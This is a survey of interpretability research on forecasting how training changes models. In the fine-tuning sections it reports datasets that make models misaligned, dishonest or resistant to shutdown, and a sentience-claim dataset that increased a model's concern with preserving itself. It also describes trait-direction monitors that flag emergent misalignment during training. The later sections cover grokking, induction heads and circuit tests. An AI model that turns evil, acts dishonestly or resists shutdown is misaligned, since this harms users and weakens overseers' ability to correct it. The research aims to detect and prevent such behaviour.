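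Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they already knew about the fault they were studying and could easily measure it. When they ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, so a researcher who didn't know about the fault might have noticed them. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* later found that fine-tuning also weakens some features, and that reactivating them can make a misaligned model behave well again. But repairing the model didn't require identifying features, since fine-tuning it on 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment.

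### Persona vectors and the projection difference

A forecast needs a measurement that researchers can make before training. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed one in *Persona Vectors* (2025). To find a direction for a trait such as evil, they gave a model instructions to be evil and instructions to be good, and compared its activations. The direction is

v = (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻) / ‖h̄⁺ − h̄⁻‖

where h̄⁺ is the average activation under the first kind of instruction and h̄⁻ the average under the second. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, describe a similar recipe in detail. They wrote five instructions of each kind and combined each with the same 30 questions, which gave 150 activations on each side. They then chose a layer where steering along the directions had a strong effect but left the model coherent.

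These directions seem to be stable. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found them in the language model OLMo-3 after 0.22% of its initial training, and the directions extracted at that point could still steer the finished model. A direction extracted before fine-tuning therefore has a good chance of meaning the same thing afterwards.

To forecast what a dataset will do, Chen and colleagues compared its responses with the ones the model would have written itself. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula for one example:

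projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response in the training data, y′ is the model's own response, and a is the activations for a prompt and response together. The score for a dataset is the average over its examples.

Suppose the activations have only two coordinates and v = (0.6, 0.8). On a question about headaches, the training response has activations (3, 4), which project to 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The model's own response has activations (2, 1), which project to 2, so the difference is 3. On a question about gardening, the two projections are 2.2 and 2.4, so the difference is −0.2. The average difference is 1.4, so the forecast is that training on these examples will make the model more evil.

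The subtraction matters for data such as fiction. A villain's speech might project to 5.6, higher than the headache answer. But if the model's own version of the speech would project to 5.4, the difference is only 0.2, and training on the speech should change the model little.

Kowal and colleagues show why this might work. Influence functions estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. They take a lot of compute because they account for how the training examples interact and how a change to the weights carries over from one input to another. Ignoring both effects is a drastic simplification that needed testing, but it reduces the formula to something roughly proportional to the projection difference.

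Their test used four datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as wrong medical advice or mistakes in maths. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-ranked ones, and retrained the model, which substantially reduced its evil score. Their own method, which combines influence functions with a trait direction, did best on all four datasets. The projection difference did about as well as ordinary influence functions in many cases, and it took 142 seconds per 1,000 examples instead of 1,161.

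The ranking was a real prediction, because retraining could have shown it to be wrong. But finding the worst examples in a dataset that is half bad is much easier than finding one harmful dataset among hundreds that look harmless. There is also a simpler baseline than influence functions, which is to ask a language model to read the data. *DataShield* (2026), which uses a similar projection to filter out examples that weaken a model's safety training, checked its scores against GPT-4's ratings of the data. Close agreement would make the scores more credible, but it would also mean they add little to GPT-4's ratings.

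Nghiem and colleagues fitted a monitor that uses trait directions on four datasets and tested it on three held-out ones, which contained sequences of "evil" numbers, risky financial advice, and subtly wrong medical, legal and security advice. The monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous versions of the models and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. This is impressive, but the monitor measures a model during training, so it detects a change that has already begun.

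### Is there one misalignment direction?

A single direction for misalignment would make the effects of fine-tuning much easier to forecast. Anna Soligo and colleagues argued in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets end up with nearly the same misalignment direction. The directions they extracted mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

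Li and colleagues point out that those datasets had the same format, in which a user asks for advice and gets a bad answer. In the model Olmo 3.1, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. When they removed the medical-advice direction from the model trained on medical advice, misaligned answers fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code direction instead increased them to 15.3%, so using that direction as a safeguard would have made the model worse.

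They also changed the datasets' format but kept their content, for example by turning medical questions into requests for code. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) similarly found that seemingly minor properties of the training data had large effects.

The training method matters too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes training the same model on the same insecure code in two ways. Low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, strengthened the misaligned persona, while full fine-tuning did not. The projection difference would have given the same forecast for both, because it depends only on the data and the original model.

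Li and colleagues go further and reject the idea that fine-tuning gives a model an evil persona. They argue that fine-tuned models were most evil on prompts that resembled the training data, whereas models that were simply told to be evil showed no such pattern. But the models told to be evil varied widely. The correlation between evil and distance from the training data was −0.66 in Olmo and +0.69 in Gemma, and averaging these with two weaker results gives almost zero. Training could also strengthen a persona more in some contexts than in others. The results count against a complete switch to an evil character, but not against the weaker claim that fine-tuning makes such a character more likely to appear.

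### Changing what the model learns

If a persona causes the misalignment, then blocking the persona during training should change how the model generalises. Helena Casademunt and colleagues developed this idea in 2025 as concept ablation fine-tuning. They find the directions for an unwanted concept and erase them from the activations throughout training, so that the model has to fit the data in some other way. For a single direction v of length 1, the activations h become

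h′ = h − (h · v)v

A model trained on insecure code this way should still learn to write it, but have less reason to become malicious elsewhere.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that steering a model away from an evil persona during training raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%, although one might expect it to help. Steering by the same amount in a random direction lowered misalignment, as did erasing the persona direction in the same kind of training.

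The algebra suggests that the model learns to compensate for the steering. Steering away subtracts a fixed amount, giving h′ = h − cv, which the model can cancel by learning to push h further along v. When the steering stops after training, the extra push remains. Erasing the direction removes any such push, so learning it has no benefit. Chen and colleagues had already used the same reasoning to *add* an evil direction during training, which reduces the pressure on the model to become evil by itself. The increase to 51% is a surprising consequence of this older idea, although it comes from one training run per condition on a fairly small model.

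Inoculation prompting is a simple alternative to adding a direction. Researchers add a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, so that the model learns to show it only when asked. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) found that both methods protected an ordinary model from becoming evil. But when the model had already been trained on evil data, adding the direction reduced the trait far more. Directions for other traits gave little protection, so the benefit probably depended on having found roughly the right one. This is one of the clearer cases in which using an internal direction worked better than a method that doesn't use the model's internals, though the direction was used to control a change, not to predict one.

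### Traces of the training data

Fine-tuning also leaves traces in a model that researchers can use to infer what data it was trained on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran models on the first few words of random web pages, before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations. The web pages were unrelated to the fine-tuning data. But when the researchers added this difference to the activations of a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

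They gave these readings to an AI agent and asked it what each of 33 models had learned. The agent could question each model up to five times, and it got the general subject right for 91% of them. An agent without the readings got it right for 39%, even though it could question each model up to fifty times. In one case, the readings showed that a model trained only on sequences of numbers had acquired a preference for cats.

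This beats a reasonable baseline by a wide margin, but the traces come largely from an artificial kind of training. Minder and colleagues think the models overfit because every training example was about the same thing. When they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agent could no longer identify the subject reliably. The broad training that turns a model into a chatbot left few or no traces. Concept ablation did little to remove the traces. The result is most useful as a warning about the planted faults in auditing games. A developer who already has the training data has less need to reconstruct it.

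### Forecasts from the original model

Li and colleagues tried to predict which prompts would make a fine-tuned model misbehave. They ran the original model on 822 prompts and on the bad training data, and measured how far each prompt's activations were from the average activations on the training data. They expected closer prompts to get more evil answers after fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and how evil the answers were averaged −0.73. Before fine-tuning it was −0.07, so the prompts close to the data were not just ones that already got evil answers.

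The calculation uses only information available before training, but two choices make the result look stronger. Li and colleagues report the layer that gave the best correlation, which they could pick only after seeing the results, though many other layers also worked. They also grouped the prompts into bins of up to 20 and averaged the scores in each, and the correlation seems to be between these averages. If distance explains a share s of the variation between single prompts, it explains about

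s / (s + (1 − s)/20)

of the variation between bins, because averaging removes most of the noise. A correlation of −0.73 between bins then requires s to be only about 5%, or a correlation of −0.23 between single prompts. That could still help a developer decide which prompts to test first, but it wouldn't say much about any one of them.

When Li and colleagues added random words to the end of a prompt, the model's evil scores changed a lot, but distance did not predict these changes either. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on other prompts did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. However, a developer would have to fine-tune the model before fitting that direction.

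Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* Activations from before fine-tuning explained 20–50% of the variation in how well fine-tuned models behaved on different questions. They also had to fit their formula to scores from after training, though they tested it on held-out questions. They described each question by how it projected onto 150 randomly chosen activations, which they didn't try to interpret. So the activations contain useful information about what training will do, but extracting it may not require knowing what any direction means.

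### Forecasts without looking inside

Reading the training data can help predict how fine-tuning will change a model, even when the data look ordinary. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 small, ordinary-looking datasets that change a model's behaviour in hard-to-predict ways, such as making it resist being shut down. They showed 64 datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked them to predict a behaviour that each would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time.

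Any method based on activations should have to beat that 86%, because asking a language model is easy and needs no access to the weights. However, Ye and colleagues searched for datasets whose effects language models fail to predict, so the full collection is biased against this baseline. Datasets not selected this way would give a fairer test.

In October 2026, Hunter, Terry and colleagues published *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, the broadest behavioural study of side effects so far covered here. They fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of one trait at a time, such as cooperation or narcissism, and measured what happened to the other traits in a set of 24. Some of the side effects were strange. Training on cooperation made models more willing to help with harmful requests, and training a model to claim that it was sentient made it more concerned with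 preserving itself. They then compared several ways of predicting these effects:

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with the actual side effects |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| Telling the model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning the model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's forecast | up to 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
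| The model's forecast about itself | 0.24 |

Claude made its forecasts without seeing the results, so it could not have fitted the forecasts to them. Its forecasts were much less accurate than those made by assuming that every kind of fine-tuning has the same side effects. Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, tended to go back to behaving more as it had before it was trained as a chatbot, whatever trait it was learning. The best forecast came from training another model on the same data, which a developer could do with a smaller model before training an expensive one.

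In an earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues measured how fine-tuning on each of 24 traits shifted a model's activations, though they did not test a projection difference. About half the length of each shift was common to all 24. After they removed this common part, the shifts for traits with opposite effects on behaviour were no more opposed than those for random pairs. Of six groups of related behaviours, only the one to do with empathy showed up in the activations more clearly than chance would explain. These results make it less likely that one can predict the side effects of fine-tuning from the angles between a few directions. They don't refute persona vectors, which come from instructions rather than fine-tuning.

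So there is little evidence that internal directions improve on the best behavioural forecasts. They can rank training examples quickly and sometimes control what a model learns better than a prompt does. But none of the activation-based studies above reports a forecast published before training, and few compare their forecasts with those of a strong language model that has read the data. A fair test would fix the traits, layer and scoring in advance, then compare forecasts from a projection difference, a language model and a small trial run on the same unseen datasets. It would also score the methods in combination, since a projection difference could be less accurate than a language model overall and still catch some cases the language model misses.

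A projection difference also requires someone to choose the trait first, which is a problem if nobody has thought of the side effect. Ye and colleagues describe a recent case in which the trait was an obvious one to check for. A dataset meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made it more dishonest, and this was discovered only after Anthropic had released the model. Anthropic could calculate the projection difference for that dataset and for the others it used in the same training, and publish where the business data ranks. If the business data stands out but looks harmless to a language model that doesn't know about the case, then checking the activations could have caught a real fault before release.

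## Predicting sudden changes during training

Developers also want to predict what a model will learn during its original training. This is difficult when an ability appears suddenly, because tests on earlier versions of the model give little sign of it. The best-understood example is grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues discovered in small networks trained on arithmetic and similar puzzles. These networks quickly memorise their training examples but get new ones wrong. If training continues, often for many times as long, they abruptly start getting new ones right too.

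### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and they trained the network on 30% of them. It soon answered all of these correctly, but it did badly on the other 70% until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

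The network treats numbers as angles. For a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, it turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), does the same for b, and combines them:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because a + b − c is then a multiple of 113. One frequency isn't enough, since with k = 14 an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network adds up the scores for five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the right answer scores 1 on all of them.

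To check this, Nanda and colleagues deleted frequencies from the network's output. Deleting any of the five made the loss much worse, while deleting everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

They turned these deletions into two measures they could compute on copies of the network saved earlier in training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies remain in its output. Excluded loss is its loss on the training questions when those five frequencies are removed. A network that has only memorised the training answers should have a high restricted loss and a low excluded loss, because it doesn't use the key frequencies.

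| Epochs | Loss on new questions | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

So the network built the circle method over about 8,000 epochs, while its answers to new questions stayed wrong. Those answers improved only when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers that had been interfering.

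### A forecast or a redescription?

Nanda and colleagues could not have used these measures to forecast the jump. They took the five frequencies from the finished network, and other networks use different ones, so someone watching a new run wouldn't know which to keep. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by adding up the contributions of all 56 possible frequencies. But a forecast also needs a threshold, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to predict when the jump would happen.

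The measures are still more than a redescription. Nanda and colleagues defined them from the finished network, so their gradual movement earlier in training was a use-novel result. This result also counted against the rival explanation that training moves randomly among solutions that fit the training data until it reaches one that generalises. That explanation would lead us to expect restricted loss to stay high until shortly before the jump.

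Researchers have since looked for warnings that don't require reverse-engineering the network. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured how strongly the loss curves in directions perpendicular to the path the weights are following. This curvature rose sharply 600 to 1,600 steps before small networks generalised, while training loss and accuracy gave no warning. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) proposes another signal, a collapse in spectral entropy, which roughly measures how many directions a network is using. The paper argues that no earlier account had a single measure that causally precedes grokking, predicts it with known accuracy, and has a stable threshold.

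A signal that always comes before grokking could also appear in networks that never grok. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried a spectral measure that seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it failed a preregistered test. It gave false alarms on networks that never generalised, and it mostly detected Howe's own changes to the training. This is a good reason to ask for the other signals' false-alarm rates, though it doesn't refute those signals.

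### Ungrokking

Varma and colleagues tried to explain why a network would abandon memorised answers that already work. Training with weight decay minimises

prediction error + (α/2)‖θ‖²

where θ is the network's weights and α is the strength of the weight decay. The network can reduce the first term by giving the right answers higher scores, but this usually takes larger weights, which increase the second term. A circuit that reaches the same scores with smaller weights is therefore more *efficient*, and training strengthens it at the expense of the other. If the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the result is grokking.

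The theory also predicts when this should stop happening. A memorising circuit has to store each training example, so its weight penalty grows with the training set, while a generalising circuit's penalty stays the same because it already answers new questions correctly. If, to use made-up numbers, the penalty were 600 units for the generalising circuit and 1 unit per example for the memorising one, memorising would have the smaller penalty below 600 examples and the larger one above. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size. Doubling α doubles both penalties, so it shouldn't move the crossover.

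This led them to the strange prediction that a grokked network would go back to memorising if it continued training on fewer examples than the critical size, because memorising would then be more efficient. They called this ungrokking. They predicted that it would set in sharply around a particular dataset size, and that this size would not depend on the strength of the weight decay.

They first tested the assumption about weight size. They made purely memorising networks by training on random answers. As the number of examples grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, but generalising networks didn't. Then they trained networks on all 12,769 questions until they answered every one correctly, and continued training them on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the left-out questions collapsed to nearly zero. The accuracy curves for different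 strengths of weight decay overlapped almost perfectly. They also found ungrokking on many other tasks, and in most of them the crossover didn't depend on weight decay.

This is one of the best examples of a novel prediction in the field. The network already gave the right answer to every question, and nothing in the smaller dataset contradicted those answers, so someone without the theory would probably have expected nothing to happen. Catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while learning new ones, was already known, but it typically involves new examples. It would also be natural to guess that stronger weight decay causes more forgetting. Varma and colleagues published the predictions together with the results, so we have only their word that the predictions came first. But as far as they knew, nobody had reported ungrokking before, so they weren't fitting the theory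 to a known fact.

Their other new phenomenon, semi-grokking, is weaker evidence. Near the critical size the two circuits are about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture of both and generalise only partly, or it might end up with just one. The theory allows either outcome, so a failure to find semi-grokking would not have counted against it. At least 6 of 200 runs on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 examples clearly semi-grokked. Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalised fully with more training.

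The numbers also don't quite fit a single critical size. One semi-grokking run reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while ungrokking networks ended up at about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. If the same critical size governed both, these dataset sizes should have been closer. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is an "oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds.

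A more serious problem is that some networks grok without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that something else about training also favours efficient circuits, a suggestion Lakatos would place in the theory's protective belt. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple setting in which grokking happens without weight decay, and finds that the starting weights, the strength of the pattern, regularisation (such as weight decay) and the amount of data together determine whether and when it occurs. Similar learning curves can therefore have different causes, and circuit efficiency is probably only one of them.

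Varma and colleagues detected ungrokking from test accuracy alone, so how much credit interpretability deserves is open to question. They did use the circle method to confirm that their generalising networks generalised in the expected way. They also say that measures of the two circuits' strength, based on the work of Nanda and colleagues, were very useful for forming the theory. So the detailed study of one finished network helped another group predict something new about training, although testing the prediction did not require those details.

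### The bump in the loss curve

In language models, the best-known sudden change is the appearance of induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared and the text now reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which marks each token with the one before it. The induction head then attends to the token marked "Mrs", which is "Dursley", and copies it.

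Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads formed abruptly, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The loss curve had a small bump in the same period. The models also suddenly got better at using earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues measured this by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token than on the 50th. The gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, so by then the model gave the correct 500th token roughly e^0.4 ≈ 1.5 times the probability it gave the correct 50th.

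One-layer models never went through this change, presumably because they can't combine heads from two layers. Olsson and colleagues therefore modified the key, which is what an attention head matches against when it looks for a token. They replaced the key kⱼ of token j with

s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

where s is a learned number between 0 and 1. A single layer can now search by the previous token. If induction heads cause the change, one-layer models should now go through it, and deeper models might do so earlier. Both happened. The first result was a risky prediction, and the second correctly predicted the direction in which the timing would move. But neither gave a date, and Olsson and colleagues stress that for large models their evidence was mostly correlational.

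Some apparently sudden changes come from how people score a model. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model's chance of getting each one right rises from 80% to 95%. Its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% to 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%, so a benchmark that requires perfect answers shows a leap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the dispute over such jumps and concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all, since some also appear in smooth measures. The induction bump, for example, appears in the loss itself.

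### Measuring how freely the weights can move

It is easy to look for induction heads in a new model because researchers know what they do. The local learning coefficient (LLC) might also detect changes that nobody has described. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced it as a measure of a network's complexity, based on how far the weights can move before the loss gets worse. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region around the current weights in which the loss rises by less than ε. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) gives the full formula. As ε shrinks towards zero,

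V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is a positive whole number. When m is 1, the logarithm disappears.

Suppose a network has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The region where the loss is below ε is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁² instead, the second weight can take any value within some fixed range. The region is then a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = ½. A lower LLC means that more of the weights can change without affecting the loss, so the network is simpler than its number of weights suggests.

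Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked the LLC while a small language model trained and divided the training into five stages, which *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists. The model first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns, then formed previous-token heads, and then induction heads. Hoogland and colleagues couldn't determine what mainly changed in the fifth stage. The LLC may have detected a change that other measures miss, or the boundary may not mean much. Finding a new mechanism that forms at that point would be good evidence for the LLC.

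Researchers estimate it by sampling weights near the current ones, and they have to choose how far to look. If they look too far, they include neighbouring solutions, and if they don't look far enough, they miss part of the region. The definition also assumes that the network is at a minimum of the loss, which is often untrue in the middle of training. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the usual fix for this ad hoc.

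A simpler method, which uses only the model's outputs, can also find stages. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares a model's predictions with simple statistics about words. Early in training, the predictions increasingly follow how common each word is. Later they depend more on sequences of five words. The same phases appear in models with different designs and training data. Barez and colleagues report that most evidence for the LLC is retrospective, and that nobody has used the LLC to predict a transition before it occurred.

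### Forecasting induction heads

A developer can estimate when induction heads will form without looking inside the model at all. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted the equation

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where U is the number of updates to the weights before induction heads emerge, B is the number of text sequences in each update, and C is their length in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, it gives about 2,800 updates. Model size made no significant difference. The predicted and observed points had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights.

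Aoyama and colleagues fitted this equation to runs they had already examined, so the correlation doesn't show how well it predicts new ones. The equation can also be far off for individual runs. For the Pythia models, which trained on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it gives about 0.8 billion tokens, but Howe found almost no sign of induction heads in them at 1.07 billion. The training task matters too. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that longer sequences slow the emergence of induction heads, whereas in the equation they reduce the number of updates needed. Aoyama and colleagues think that longer sequences have several effects, including giving the model more repeated pairs to learn from and making the right pair harder to find, and that the balance depends on the task.

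The equation gives the same answer for every run with the same settings. Howe tried to improve on this by using the mechanism. An induction head needs a previous-token head, so the previous-token head should form first. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random starting weights. Induction emerged at between 5,650 and 7,400 steps. The order in which the runs formed previous-token heads almost perfectly matched the order in which induction emerged (a correlation of 0.977), and the previous-token head formed a median of 975 steps before induction. A rule based on the training loss predicted the order equally well, but it gave only 50 steps of warning, when the change was already under way.

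Howe then fixed the rule, recorded it publicly, and tested it on new runs. The rule predicted that induction would emerge between 825 and 1,125 steps after the previous-token head formed. This was right for all 10 runs of a wider network and for 9 of 10 runs in a new language. A prediction based only on the outcomes of the first 30 runs would have needed an interval of 1,750 steps to cover them all, compared with 300 for Howe's rule. So looking inside the network provided predictive information that the loss curve and repeated runs could not.

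Howe also tried to break the rule and partly succeeded. In another artificial language, previous-token heads are useful even without induction, and they formed in all ten networks that Howe had prevented from learning induction. This gave ten false alarms. Requiring an early improvement in behaviour as well removed the false alarms and still gave a median of 1,900 steps of warning. Changing the learning rate or the batch size broke the rule in a different way, by more than doubling the 975-step gap.

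Looking back over 80 runs, Howe noticed that induction emerged at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off. A version of this rule then passed a new blind test on five runs. The test was made easier by a wide predicted interval, which ran from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. For an alarm at step 5,500, that is 1,375 steps, not much narrower than the whole spread of the first 30 runs. The rule is better for comparing different training settings than for telling one run from another.

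This is the strongest forecasting result so far, partly because Howe lists the failed predictions alongside the successful ones. But it comes from one author and concerns one ability, and all the blind tests used two-layer networks and artificial languages. In the public Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2 models, previous-token heads did appear before induction, as Howe had predicted, but the saved copies of those models are too far apart in training to test the timing.

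### A change that ordinary tests miss

A network can also change how it solves a task without getting better at it. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (November 2026), Li and Webb trained small networks to continue abstract patterns. In the ABB pattern, for example, the second and third items match, so "dog cat cat, sun moon" should continue with "moon". A network could learn the rule itself or rely on statistics about particular tokens.

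To tell which, Li and Webb averaged the activations for each rule, swapped one average for the other, and counted how often the network's answer switched to the other rule. Networks that already solved the task with two rules and a vocabulary of 100 tokens switched only 5% of the time. With ten rules, they switched 95% of the time, as did nearly all networks with two rules and a vocabulary of 500 or more. Even networks without attention learned the rule when the data were varied enough, so the variety of the data seems to matter more than the network's design.

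Li and Webb kept training networks with small vocabularies long after the networks had solved the task, and the switching rate eventually rose sharply. This resembles grokking, except that accuracy on ordinary test questions was already high and would have given little sign of the change. They used no weight decay, which is further evidence that weight decay can't fully explain such late changes. Their work identifies conditions that make the mechanism more likely to form, but it doesn't predict when it will.

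### Has anyone forecast a change in a large model?

No one seems to have used a measurement from inside a large model to forecast the timing of a sudden change before it happened. Barez and colleagues found in November 2026 that in nearly all demonstrations of early warning, researchers started from the finished mechanism and worked backwards through saved copies of the model. They also cite cases where a warning might have been possible. In some models, for instance, attention heads that track grammar appear before the models improve on a grammar test, and suppressing those heads delays the improvement.

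Behavioural methods have got a little further. Barez and colleagues describe 2024 work in which Charlie Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than usual. By measuring how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, they could use small models to predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. This method forecasts how large a training run has to be, not when during a run the ability will appear. But it addresses the question developers care about most, and it doesn't require understanding a mechanism.

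Howe explains why the small-model method is hard to transfer to the largest models. A leading company trains each of these only once, so it has no repeated runs to calibrate a forecast on. It also has no versions of them in which the ability can't form, so it can't measure false alarms. A forecast like Howe's also needs a known precursor, which researchers have for induction heads but not for most of the abilities people worry about.

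## Standards that require an explanation to predict new behaviour

Howe's rule for induction heads gave a range of training steps, and a run outside that range counted as a failure of the rule. Explanations of neurons and circuits rarely come with such definite predictions. Researchers have proposed several tests that require them. Some of these tests are much harder to pass than others, but a bad explanation can pass any of them.

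### Simulating a neuron from its description

The least demanding test is whether someone can predict a neuron's activity from a description of it alone. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2, and had GPT-4 describe what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used only the description to guess how active the neuron would be on each token of other passages. The researchers scored each description by how well the guesses correlated with the real activations, and most descriptions scored poorly.

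A description can score highly and still be wrong. Later in 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues rechecked the descriptions with the highest confidence ratings and found high error rates. Changing the neurons also had little or no effect on how the model handled the concepts they supposedly represented.

A description can be right about when a neuron is active but miss what it does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the word "John" more likely, both for the writer of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The automated description covers only when the neuron activates and doesn't mention John.

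### Testing a circuit

Kevin Wang and colleagues set the usual standards for circuits in 2022. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Let F be the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. They found a circuit C of 26 attention heads in the model M and tested it in three ways:

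- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. To get F(C), they replaced the activations of every head outside the circuit with averages.
- Completeness: |F(M without K) − F(C without K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit. Removing the same heads should hurt the model and the circuit equally.
- Minimality: for every head in the circuit, there should be some set K such that removing the head as well as K changes F(C) a lot.

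Completeness matters because GPT-2 has backup heads that take over when the main ones are switched off. A circuit that omits the backups can match the model well until someone removes a main head. The circuit then fails, while the model keeps working. The 26 heads have 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million, which is too many to check them all. Wang and colleagues checked some, and the results suggested gaps in their explanation.

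Averaging can also hide a bad circuit. Suppose the model scores the right name 3 points above the wrong one on every sentence, while the circuit scores it 6 points above on half the sentences and 0 on the rest. Both average 3 points, so the circuit looks perfectly faithful even though it's useless on half the sentences. Joseph Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that faithfulness scores also partly reflect choices made in the test, such as what replaces the removed heads.

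Faithfulness compares only outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would also want the intermediate steps to match. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, comes closer to testing that. If an explanation implies that a difference between inputs doesn't matter to part of the network, then replacing that part's activations with those from an input with that difference shouldn't change the network's behaviour.

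For example, suppose the explanation is that one head passes on only whether the repeated name came first or second. In the sentence about Mary and John, the repeated name came second. A researcher can therefore replace the head's activations with those from "When Tom and Anna went to the park, Anna gave a ball to", and the model should still answer "Mary". Causal scrubbing makes every swap that the explanation allows, all through the network, and then measures

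share recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

where L_model is the model's normal loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after the swaps, and L_random is the loss when its outputs come from unrelated inputs. If these are 0.5, 1 and 3, the explanation recovers 2/2.5 = 80%.

The easiest way to get a high causal scrubbing score without explaining anything is to claim that everything matters. That explanation allows no activations to be swapped, so it recovers 100% of the model's performance. A score therefore means little without some measure of how much the explanation allowed the researcher to change.

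Claudia Shi and colleagues turned several of these ideas into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). In their strict tests, the circuit should do as well as the whole model, the rest of the network should carry no information about the answer, and the circuit should have no unnecessary parts. In looser tests, the circuit only has to do better than random circuits. They tested six circuits. The two that researchers had built by hand met the strict standards, while the four found in trained networks met them to varying degrees.

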